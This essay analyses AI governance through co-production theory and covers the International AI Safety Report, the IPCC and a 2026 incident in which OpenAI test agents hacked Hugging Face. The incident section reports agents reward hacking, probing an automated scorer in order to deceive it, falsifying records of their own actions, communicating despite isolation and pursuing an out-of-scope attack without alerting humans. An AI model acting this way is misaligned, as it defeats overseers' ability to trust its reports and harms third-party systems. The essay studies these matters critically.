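The category of general-purpose AI is also flexible. Bengio and colleagues include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because people can adapt models like it to several tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. The 2023 paper that defined frontier AI had excluded narrow systems, including drug-discovery software. Including biological models makes sense in a report that assesses the risk of biological weapons, but it suggests that the dangers people already had in mind influenced what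 counted as general-purpose.

The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope again in 2026, to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. It also dropped the separate sections on market concentration and on the gap between countries in AI research, and added one on risks to human autonomy. It argued that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies cover the broader harms. One of these bodies is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Brookings, a Washington research organisation, the panel's first report informed a meeting of all 193 UN member states in Geneva in 2026.

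If uncertainty is the criterion for inclusion, a harm can be excluded because the evidence for it is good. But the writers did not apply the criterion consistently, since they kept scams and non-consensual sexual images, harms whose occurrence they call well documented. Someone also had to judge which subjects deserved governments' attention. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that AI safety is closely tied to inclusion for India and the Global South, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. The sections dropped from the report included the one closest to his concern, on the research gap between countries.

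### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 edition's central idea is the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Acting too early may lead policymakers to entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

For example, after the writers had finished the first edition, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, that were far better than those of any earlier model on several difficult tests. Bengio added a note about the results but could not report what o3 did in practice, because no public information existed.

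Researchers can establish that evidence lags behind capabilities. When they call this a dilemma, they also define the decision that policymakers face, as a choice between two possible errors. A simple calculation shows which parts of that decision evidence can settle. Suppose that a rule would prevent a harm of size *H* if a danger is real, and would waste a cost *C* if it is not. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, acting early has the lower expected loss when

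*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Governments should act at any probability above 10 per cent if the harm would be nine times as bad as a needless rule, but only above 50 per cent if the two would be equally bad. Evidence can narrow the estimate of that probability and help predict the effects of the harm and the rule, but it cannot determine how many lost jobs or delayed medicines would be as bad as a given risk of an epidemic. The International AI Safety Report does not say whether a needless rule or a failure to prevent harm would be worse, and to that extent it keeps to the evidence.

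Framing the decision as a choice between acting and waiting still leaves out some options. It treats the shortage of evidence as a condition that policymakers must cope with, although Bengio and colleagues also report that developers have incentives to withhold important information. Governments can require developers to disclose test results, which would be early action on limited evidence but would also produce more evidence. They can also decide who has to supply the proof, as American regulators did with formaldehyde.

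The International AI Safety Report is more cautious about the future. It says that by 2030 progress could "slow or plateau", "continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically", and it presents four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to acceleration. Governments can easily agree on a range this wide because it is compatible with almost any policy. Bengio concluded from this range in an interview that a wise strategy is to prepare for all the plausible scenarios.

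He gave that advice outside the report, but parts of the report also come close to advice. According to one heading in the 2026 summary, layering several approaches "offers more robust risk management". This is a claim about what works, which evidence can support, but most officials who read it would conclude that they ought to layer approaches.

### How climate became a global problem

The UK government said that initiatives such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired the report's guiding principles, and Bengio also named the IPCC as an inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Clark Miller's chapter in *States of Knowledge* explains how the IPCC acquired its authority.

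For most of the twentieth century, Miller writes, meteorologists treated climate as the average of local weather. In 1966 the US National Academy of Sciences discussed warming from carbon dioxide, but noted that natural climate changes had sometimes been catastrophic in particular places without halting civilisation. On that view, the problem didn't require a global authority. Scientists then built computer models that represented the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation as one system. By 1988, when the UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization set up the IPCC, many scientists and officials believed that the whole system was at risk, which seemed to require a global institution. The IPCC organised its reports around the idea of a single system, and its international membership made that idea credible in countries that would have been suspicious of a few American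 and European scientists.

The IPCC became a technical adviser partly because governments disagreed about who should negotiate the climate treaty. It began without a clear line between science and politics. One of its three working groups dealt with policy responses, and the head of the UN Environment Programme wanted the IPCC to host the treaty negotiations. Developing countries objected that poverty, fairness and access to technology were political matters, and in 1990 they voted for a separate negotiating body. They criticised the IPCC less once it seemed to have lost the power to make political decisions. In late 1991 the IPCC extended the peer-review rules of its science group to the other two groups.

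Frontier AI took shape as a subject together with the panel that studies it, as climate change did with the IPCC. The category was new and disputed when governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the report's writers have since redrawn the category's limits twice. In both cases, having an international panel also strengthens the claim that the danger concerns every country. Governments wanted advice, which explains why they commissioned a review after Bletchley but not why it covers only some kinds of AI.

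The two bodies differ in how far outsiders can repeat the research they use. Several centres run their own climate models and can compare the results, although Miller reports that researchers in developing countries distrusted a picture based on laboratories in North America, Europe and Japan. Most of the leading AI models, by contrast, belong to companies. Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' security analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. They also report that several developers added safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices with biological weapons. Outsiders can study models that anyone may download, but they need a company's permission to repeat its tests on an unreleased model.

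### The case for the line

Separating evidence from policy has practical benefits, even though the report sometimes mixes them. China and the EU regulate AI in very different ways and could hardly have agreed on a list of recommended laws, but both kept nominees on the panel. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names the country's panel member and repeats that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, which makes it easier for a government to publicise the findings without committing itself to anything.

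The rule also lets the writers admit disagreement. The UK government said that the interim report highlighted dissent as well as consensus, and the contributors to the first full edition said they still disagreed on questions "minor and major". In 2026 the writers noted that economists disagree about how many jobs AI will destroy, and that nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. A committee that had to make recommendations would have been under pressure to settle or play down such questions.

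Miller describes a drawback of this arrangement. President George W. Bush's administration formally accepted the IPCC's science in 2001 while rejecting the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that limited emissions. Separating science from policy made it easy to agree with the scientists and still do nothing, but it also let the findings keep their official standing in the United States after the country abandoned the treaty. The AI report lost that standing in 2026, when the American government declined to sign it even though signing required no action.

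In a later chapter, *Re-imagining the IPCC*, Miller credits the panel with shaping how the public imagines the climate emergency, but is less sure that it can help the institutions that now have to end the use of fossil fuels. A body that is good at establishing that a danger exists may be less useful to officials who already accept the danger and need to choose a remedy.

### What would show that the line holds

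Hai's *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* uses records of IPCC negotiations to show that states try to make the IPCC's consensus statements match their bargaining positions. Governments have fewer opportunities to do this with the AI report because its panel only advises, whereas the IPCC's member governments have the final say over IPCC reports. If the secretariat published each panel member's comments alongside the writers' replies, researchers could test whether this difference matters. The separation of evidence from policy would look sound if the writers' decisions depended on the quality of the evidence offered and not on the policy of the nominating government. The UK government promised in 2024 that the process would be open and publicly known, but made an exception for confidential and classified material.

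Another sign of independence is that the 2026 edition includes a finding that embarrasses a sponsor. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This is awkward for the AI Security Institute, which helps to run the secretariat and specialises in such tests, although the institute could also use the finding to argue for more funding.

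The choice of subjects is a harder test of the separation between evidence and policy. The International AI Safety Report dropped bias as a subject in the first edition produced after its host institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. The report attributes its narrower scope to extensive consultation and to the work of other bodies, and the timing does not show that British officials influenced the choice. A public record of who proposed and who opposed each change would help to show whether the choice was made on scientific grounds or followed the sponsors' priorities.

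## The Hugging Face breach of 2026: who counts as an independent investigator

The International AI Safety Report reviews evidence that other people have published. After an accident, somebody has to produce the evidence first, and the company responsible may own nearly all of it. OpenAI was in that position in July 2026. While it was testing the hacking abilities of several models, agents running on those models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally.

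On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the breach. The same day METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Because METR and Redwood wrote theirs jointly, the public got one outside account of the agents' behaviour rather than two that readers could check against each other.

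### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI brought in two sets of outsiders. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that the security company CrowdStrike had been helping it validate its understanding of what the models had done, starting in the early days of its response. OpenAI accurately described CrowdStrike as an adviser to the company.

METR and Redwood had the different job of publishing findings under their own names. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out their terms in detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR. Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist, but METR's edition of the paper describes him as contracting with METR, and METR now lists him among its technical staff.

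OpenAI invited the three investigators and set the period they would examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free credit for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text, apart from a general description of the terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without agreement on how to describe the gap. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

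The free credit is a weak reason for suspicion. METR reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, and the credit was worth less than 1 per cent of that. METR is funded by donations, some of them from the UK AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies and from the employees of frontier developers.

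METR depends on developers for access. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it helped design the first frontier safety framework. Its co-founder Beth Barnes used to work at OpenAI, and she discusses METR's relations with developers in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024). Greenblatt had led a 2024 study of deceptive behaviour in one of Anthropic's models, with Anthropic's researchers. Because these ties extend to OpenAI's rivals, the investigators have little reason to favour OpenAI in particular, but they do have a reason to want developers to keep inviting outsiders in.

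Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they knew they might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions, so readers can trust the specific findings more than the tone.

### What the investigators saw

OpenAI first planned to give the investigators two days on its premises. They started with about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions) and soon received about 200 more. After a second visit, they estimated that these transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked and put the share at roughly 30 per cent. On a third visit, they received about 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had, and their coverage rose to just over 90 per cent.

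The investigators had no power to demand any of this. But before each return visit they drafted a report and noted its gaps, so OpenAI had to either supply more data or publish alongside a report in which the investigators described its data as incomplete. This pressure worked because OpenAI wanted a credible outside report. A company that cared less about credibility could have accepted the caveats and supplied nothing more.

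The investigators never got to question the internal research model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the breach. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was analysing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

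### Three accounts of why the agents did it

Evidence about the agents' motives comes mainly from the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. "Motive" here means the aim that appears in that text, whatever else may have happened inside the model.

OpenAI said in July that the models had only been trying to solve the test they were set, and Hugging Face then published a report that supported this. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). On this account, the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test.

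OpenAI also concluded that the agents had tried to cheat by finding solutions online. It called this reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. It blamed the scale of the episode on a combination of three conditions: some tasks were impossible, the models kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal.

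OpenAI has good evidence for the first condition. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get around an automated scorer. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible and had found an improper way to generate the expected answer. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject such an answer, so they looked for information about how it worked. OpenAI was not running that check.

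The evidence supports refining OpenAI's account more than rejecting it. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It identified an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or earlier attempts in 89. When limited to one primary motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely.

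Even so, the difference affects what a developer should do next. If agents are trying to get the answers, the developer can hide the answers better. That will not help if the agents are trying to deceive whoever marks the test, and the developer must then also ask whether it can believe its other test results.

The two reports of 26 August nearly contradict each other on whether agents succeeded in falsifying the records of their own actions. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed to manipulate these records had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of their set, in which agents had falsified part of the record. All the cases they found were small tests. The two statements could both be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one it gave the investigators, or if the reports refer to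 different attempts, but neither report explains the discrepancy. OpenAI read the investigators' draft before publication, but they did not see OpenAI's. The investigators discovered the falsified entries only on their third visit, so a two-day inquiry would have missed them.

The outside investigators also found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

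### What the outsiders could not ask

OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that they had sometimes earned rewards for cheating and for tampering with their surroundings, and that such behaviour had become more common during training. This is an important part of the company's report, and the outsiders could not have written it. The finding is embarrassing for a developer, and a simple conflict-of-interest account would not predict that OpenAI would publish it.

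OpenAI called the breach "an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events, but its own chronology makes that hard to accept. Agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages since May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to the same kind of test and advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine certain subjects, including whether the breach was part of a wider pattern.

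On 28 July, METR published a list of questions that outsiders should ask after such an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the list included whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, which training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It reached its agreement with OpenAI the next day. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones on METR's list, but the agreement omitted METR's questions about the wider pattern, worse behaviour and training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing them. The investigators therefore had no mandate to check OpenAI's claim that its normal product safeguards can reduce the tendency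 to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI's interests and the shortage of time explain these exclusions well enough, but they do not explain why METR's longer list also dealt mainly with the agents and their training. METR had described what an investigation of a "misalignment incident" should contain one day before it agreed to carry one out, much as its predecessor had once helped to define a danger that it was equipped to test for. Its staff know how to study models, so they proposed an inquiry into models. An investigator of industrial accidents would probably have begun with the staff who let the test continue on 27 June. Co-production adds to the explanation based on interests and time by drawing attention to this gap, which would have remained even if OpenAI had agreed to everything METR asked for.

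### "Independent" after September

In September Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. The testing covered part of what the August inquiry had left out. METR had already done similar work at Anthropic in March, so the pledges extended an existing practice. Companies still decide whom to admit. METR can publish what it finds, but a bad result carries no penalty, and a developer can withdraw a pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

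On 29 September six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page. The accord has four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor that checks whether the controls work, and an "independent" committee of the company's board. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the committee reviews the audit reports and enforces repairs, and the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

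The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began its own investigation of several leading AI companies. The companies do not control this investigation, which makes it different from an inquiry controlled by the company under examination.

| | METR and Redwood's inquiry | Auditor under the accord | FTC investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | OpenAI | The company | The FTC itself |
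| Who pays | METR's donors, with free credit from OpenAI | The company that hires the auditor | The public |
| Access to evidence | What OpenAI agrees to share | What the company agrees to share | The FTC can compel testimony and documents |
| Who sees the result | The public, after OpenAI's redactions | The board committee | The FTC first |
| What follows from a bad result | Nothing fixed in advance | The committee is to enforce repairs | Possible legal action |

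"Independent" has different meanings in the first two columns. For METR, it meant refusing a fee and publishing its own conclusions. In the accord, it can describe the company's directors and an auditor whose findings the public may never read. Businesses have long used the word in this second way. An audit for a board can still be useful, because directors may learn what managers would prefer to keep from them, but it is much less useful to a government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous.

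By early December the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, when the board committees also aim to have met (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they could use to judge the controls. Abdu and Jacobs complained that AI evaluations likewise come before agreed standards and then take their place. The White House also described the auditor's task as monitoring "model safety", which is a much bigger job than checking that a company's controls work.

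Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited audits of this kind and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the accord does not answer her question. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. The state can exclude people from the registry, though a developer may still choose the most accommodating auditor on it.

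Another weakness is that METR could investigate in July only because OpenAI wanted an investigation. Illinois's SB 315 removes that choice by requiring annual audits from 2028, which would also give auditors a regular reason to look for problems before an accident. But a company can still influence a required audit if it picks the auditor, limits the evidence or negotiates the final text, as OpenAI was able to do in August.

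### Ties to developers and control over the inquiry

Readers disagreed over the word "independent" as soon as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* appeared. One commenter on the report, which also ran on the forum LessWrong, praised the work but denied that it was independent "in any sense", since OpenAI could redact the text and withhold future invitations. Another thought the report was limited but much better than having only OpenAI's account.

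The second commenter is right about this case. Without the outsiders, the public would not have learned about the falsified records and would have had only OpenAI's and Hugging Face's explanations of the motive. Few people could have replaced them at short notice, because the skills shortage that led governments to hire from developers also limits the supply of investigators. A rule that barred everyone with past ties would have left only OpenAI's report.

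Paying evaluators might attract more of them. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair payment, as in established industries. METR's refusal of fees protects it from one kind of pressure, but few organisations can raise $71 million from donors, so a rule against payment would keep the field small. Paid auditors, however, would have a reason to please their clients. A levy on developers, collected and distributed by a public body, would avoid both problems, but it would give that body influence over the auditors.

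Developers also have a fair reason to control what information outsiders take away, because a leak could reveal how to build or misuse a model. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in August, although it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. The risk of a leak justifies removing trade secrets and dangerous details from a report, but not letting a company decide which weeks the investigators may examine or whether they may ask how its training produced the behaviour.

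OpenAI's control over the August inquiry limited it much more than the investigators' past ties did. OpenAI chose the dates, held the data and had to agree to the questions. Some commenters wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. The board regularly relies on engineers from the manufacturer and the airline to help establish the facts, but it runs the investigation and writes the conclusions itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could have done the same work for a public body with those powers, with less reason to worry about being invited back.

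## Where the framework fits poorly

Few researchers have applied co-production to AI directly, so applying it to cases such as METR's August inquiry depends mostly on comparison with older subjects such as chemicals and climate. One exception is *It is currently hodgepodge* (Varanasi and Goyal, 2023), a study based on interviews with 23 practitioners from 10 organisations between April and June 2022. All of them worked on commercial AI products that were supposed to respect "responsible AI" values such as fairness and transparency. Varanasi and Goyal looked for co-production in institutions, discourses and representations, three places that Jasanoff had suggested. They found that structures imposed by management and those built up by staff both burdened particular jobs, and that conflicts between values made this worse. Practitioners had devised ten kinds of activity to get colleagues talking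 about values.

Varanasi and Goyal's study is closer to what Jasanoff calls weak co-production. They define co-production as a process by which organisations produce collective knowledge, and an ordinary study of office politics could have reached the same result. Of Jasanoff's pathways, they leave out only the making of identities, although the responsible AI specialist was a new kind of employee. They note that the values large companies had adopted, such as fairness and privacy, barely overlapped with those in a UNESCO agreement among 193 countries, such as inclusion and harmony. A researcher studying strong co-production would ask whether companies preferred values that their engineers already knew how to measure.

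Jasanoff's own remarks on AI mostly concern technology and democracy in general. Only one of the selected lectures on her website's *Media* page names AI in its title, a 2023 keynote, *Constitutions 2.0*, on what technologies such as generative AI and genome editing mean for states and citizens. She was more specific in a podcast discussion, Harvard Gazette's *Is AI friend or foe?* (2024). She found the idea of a threat from AI "inexplicit", because people described the benefits in detail but linked AI with extinction while rarely explaining how one would lead to the other. She added that societies tend not to invest in monitoring new technologies, and that the discussion had left out money.

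Her complaint fits much of the talk about extinction, but it was already out of date for frontier safety frameworks. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had published one that set thresholds for particular dangers. But specifying the dangers did not spread authority more widely, because the people who specified them mostly worked for developers or for evaluators that depended on developers.

Researchers have made more use of another of Jasanoff's concepts, the sociotechnical imaginary, which is a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions have taken up and that people expect science and technology to bring about. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses it to compare three views of AI risk, with one text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, and wants countries to jointly halt or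 strictly regulate its development. The investor Marc Andreessen argues in a manifesto that technology can solve every material problem, and treats regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms, wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems even when engineers could build them.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each view narrows the range of policies people consider possible. Their comparison shows that people who disagree about the danger also disagree about who should be in charge. They also say that critical scholarship on present harms has informed laws such as the EU's AI Act, but comparing three texts cannot establish this. None of the three texts comes from a frontier developer, although developers wrote the thresholds that American state laws now rely on.

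Bakiner compared 302 responses to the draft AI Act and found that different groups described the dangers in different, often conflicting terms. Bareis and Katzenbach found that Chinese, American, French and German policy documents all presented AI as inevitable, and argued that promises and investments then make it hard for governments to change course. Wang, who treats safety as a boundary object, points out that American limits on chip exports became a safety issue as well as a way of competing with China. These studies compare what people wrote in policy documents. A more direct test of co-production would follow one evaluation or threshold from a company's draft into an official decision.

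### A concept that fits every outcome

In almost any episode, an analyst can find a category and an institution that changed together. When the chairs of the EU code made assessing discrimination optional, co-production explained part of their decision by pointing to the tests and staff that companies already had for other risks. If the chairs had kept it compulsory, the analyst could have pointed instead to Europe's equality laws and the agencies that enforce them, and argued that this category of risk had developed with those institutions.

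Evidence supports one explanation over a rival only if it was more likely under that explanation:

P(outcome | co-production) ÷ P(outcome | rival) > 1

An account that would have fitted both versions of the code equally well gives each a probability of about a half. Any explanation that made the actual version more likely, such as the chairs' wish to get companies to sign, is therefore better supported by the outcome.

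Jasanoff can reply that she offered an idiom, not a predictive theory. Researchers can use her four pathways to decide where to look, in this case at the companies' staff and tests, which a list of lobbyists' meetings would not reveal. This is a good defence of co-production as a research method, but it does not justify the claim that a category took its final form because of co-production.

Analysts can repair the concept here by stating what they expect before they look at the evidence. For example, if risk categories depend on having people employed to test for them, developers will write detailed thresholds for discrimination only after a company or the AI Office has hired a team to measure it. A developer that wrote such thresholds with nobody to run the tests would count against the explanation. Researchers could also compare the British and American institutes, which test some of the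 same models, to see whether they come to define dangers differently as their governments' priorities diverge.

### Whether the danger is real

A regulator deciding whether to hold back a model needs to know whether it could help someone attack a power grid, but a researcher who follows the rule of symmetry does not say who is right about this.

Collins and Evans (2002) tried to fill this gap from inside STS in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, which divides the field's history into waves. In the 1950s and 1960s, scholars mostly tried to explain science's success and assumed that scientists should decide technical questions. From the 1970s, sociologists showed that experiments and theories alone do not end scientific disputes, which weakened the case for leaving decisions to certified experts. Collins and Evans accept this result but think it created what they call the Problem of Extension,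 which is that nobody can say where participation should stop once people without formal qualifications may take part in technical decisions. If "expert" is only a label that people win in a dispute, researchers can identify the experts only after the dispute is over, but governments have to choose whom to believe before then.

Collins and Evans propose a third wave, in which researchers treat expertise as a real ability and say who has it. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an informed conversation with those who do it. They also recognise experts who have experience but no certificates. One of their examples is the Cumbrian sheep farmers studied by Brian Wynne. After the Chernobyl disaster, government scientists neglected the farmers' knowledge of their land and flocks. Such experts form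 small specialist groups, so the farmers' standing does not extend to the public at large. Collins and Evans later described the theory as an argument against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of expertise.

Under Collins and Evans's theory, METR's staff would have a say in whether a cyber test of a frontier model was sound, and hospital network engineers would have a say in what an attack would do. The theory's starting point is less helpful. It is the core-set, the dozen or so scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on a dispute. Rip (2003) criticised this starting point in *Constructing Expertise*, and there is a reason to be wary of it for frontier AI, since most of the people who have experimented on an unreleased model work for its developer.

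Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, replied that expertise is more than an individual skill, because institutions and political cultures help determine which skills count. Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, attacked "the hegemony of propositionalism" (a phrase from his subtitle), the assumption that a public dispute is only about whether certain statements are true. On both views, people have to decide what the question is before they can decide who is able to answer it.

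These replies are strongest on which question to ask. The drafters of the EU code could not have used a theory of who is good at testing for hacking to decide whether discrimination belonged on the same list. The replies are weaker once people have agreed on a question. Political culture may affect what a government does about a model that completes a simulated attack, but not whether the model completed it.

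Sudall (2022) makes a similar point in *Constructive Critique*, a polemic against STS. He discusses the claim that citizens, companies and regulators together produce the perceived risk of mobile phone radiation, and objects that the radiation's physical properties also matter. This is partly unfair to Jasanoff, whose account of Mauritius depends on how much a particular sugar cane weighed and how little sucrose it held. Sudall also lists her among scholars who support the media's "post-truth turn", but Jasanoff and Simmet (2017), in *No funeral bells*, reject the "post-truth" label as unhistorical because it implies that the past was radically different.

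In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff advises officials who lack a firm answer to examine how people have framed a problem, who is vulnerable, how the effects are distributed and what people can learn. In her 2022 article on truth and trust, she adds that where science falls short, decisions must rest on prudence and concern for the vulnerable. But even a prudent regulator can't guard against every danger, and still has to decide which ones are credible enough to guard against.

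Collins and Evans suggest a solution that does not require researchers to abandon symmetry. They treat explaining how scientists reach agreement as a separate problem from deciding what to do before they agree. Co-production can help to explain how people came to agree on a danger. A regulator who has to act before people agree also needs a theory of expertise, along with sound experiments and statistics.

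### Telling co-production from capture

Saying that companies and officials made a category together can suggest that they took part as equals. Sudall complains that some producers have far more say than others, and that the more powerful are likely to see no problem with this. Jasanoff has criticised her field on similar grounds. In *ST(&)S* (Pickersgill and Jasanoff, 2018), an interview that Sudall quotes, she says most STS scholars do not feel they have things to say about "why winners should win and why losers should lose".

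When Jasanoff herself writes about digital companies, she relies on a simple explanation based on power. The summary of her chapter on Facebook and Congress in the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality Research Workshop* says American regulation failed because legislators were unwilling to restrain the country's main engine of growth. It describes the wealth from digital technology as belonging to a few "data oligarchs" who do not answer to the people.

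One plain explanation of this kind for frontier AI is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Companies can capture a regulator with money, jobs or information. Capture can also be cultural, when officials absorb an industry's outlook from the people they mix with. Capture and co-production can look alike because both can lead officials to see a danger the way developers do. The table lists evidence that would help to tell them apart.

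| What to examine | Evidence of capture | Evidence of co-production |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' view before they dealt with companies | They had a workable definition and gave it up | They had no workable definition |
| Later changes to the category | Nearly all save companies money or trouble | Some cost companies money or sales |
| Effect on the companies | Lighter duties and little else | New teams, jobs and procedures built around the category |
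| What happens once companies lose their influence | Officials return to their earlier view | The category survives because tests, staff and laws depend on it |

No single row is decisive. For instance, cultural capture could outlast the companies' influence, because officials would keep the outlook they had acquired. The officials' earlier view is the most informative evidence, but researchers need dated drafts, minutes and letters to establish it.

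The handling of discrimination in the EU code looks more like capture, because the chairs gave up a compulsory assessment, which made compliance easier. The category of frontier AI looks more like co-production, because British ministers do not appear to have had a rival definition to give up in 2023, and the category later brought companies new duties. The case for capture in the code would be much weaker if a full record of the chairs' meetings with developers showed that the chairs had settled on their technical and legal reasons before any company asked for the change.

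Co-production therefore needs to be paired with a theory of power. Where officials already had a standard they could abandon, analysts should first consider regulatory capture as an explanation, as Abraham does with drug companies. Co-production is more useful where no standard existed yet, provided that analysts also report who could have refused the result.

### Voluntary tests and closed records

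Jasanoff could reconstruct the formaldehyde dispute because American agencies had the power to refuse a company's evidence and had to publish their reasons. The British institute tests models under voluntary agreements, cannot block a release and keeps part of what it learns confidential. Analysts may see a finished threshold but not the drafts and objections behind it. They are then tempted to infer connections from timing, although two events in the same month may be unrelated.

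Secrecy also changes what outsiders can argue about. Jasanoff told Iqbal (2022) that disputes over facts are often really disputes over the credibility, honesty and integrity of the body that found the facts. Opponents in an open proceeding can also examine the data, but when only the company has the data, they can examine little except the company's credibility.

Harvard Magazine's *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist* lists seven questions Jasanoff suggests people ask when deciding how much to leave to experts. They cover who posed the questions, who claims expertise, on what authority, with what evidence, under what oversight, with what room for opposing views and with what means of settling disagreements. For OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra, the answer to most of these questions is OpenAI, and nobody outside the company had a formal way to appeal.

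A defender of co-production can reply that the concept never required a regulator. Robert Boyle had to win belief in his air pump without one. Researchers can also study secrecy itself, and Jasanoff observes in the magazine interview that intellectual property rights close many areas of knowledge to the public. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* draws lessons for AI from the early nuclear weapons complex, biotechnology and polygraph testing. Nuclear weapons may be a better comparison than formaldehyde for AI tests that companies conduct in private, although historians had to wait a long time for many of the nuclear weapons records.

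This reply works for co-production but not for regulatory science, because a voluntary test that supports no regulatory decision does not fit the definition. Analysts should instead call these tests private testing or government research, depending on who runs them. They can keep the term "regulatory science" for the EU, where the Commission has been able to restrict models since August 2026 and must justify its actions under a statute.

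### Categories that change within months

Researchers in the constitutive strand of co-production study how new objects become stable, so they will have little to explain if the objects of frontier AI governance never stabilize. Thirteen years passed between the first results of the CIIT rat study in 1979 and the workplace limit of 1992. Frontier AI has changed faster. Anthropic abandoned the evaluations prescribed in its first framework after thirteen months, and OpenAI went from its first High rating for cybersecurity to its first Critical one in seven months.

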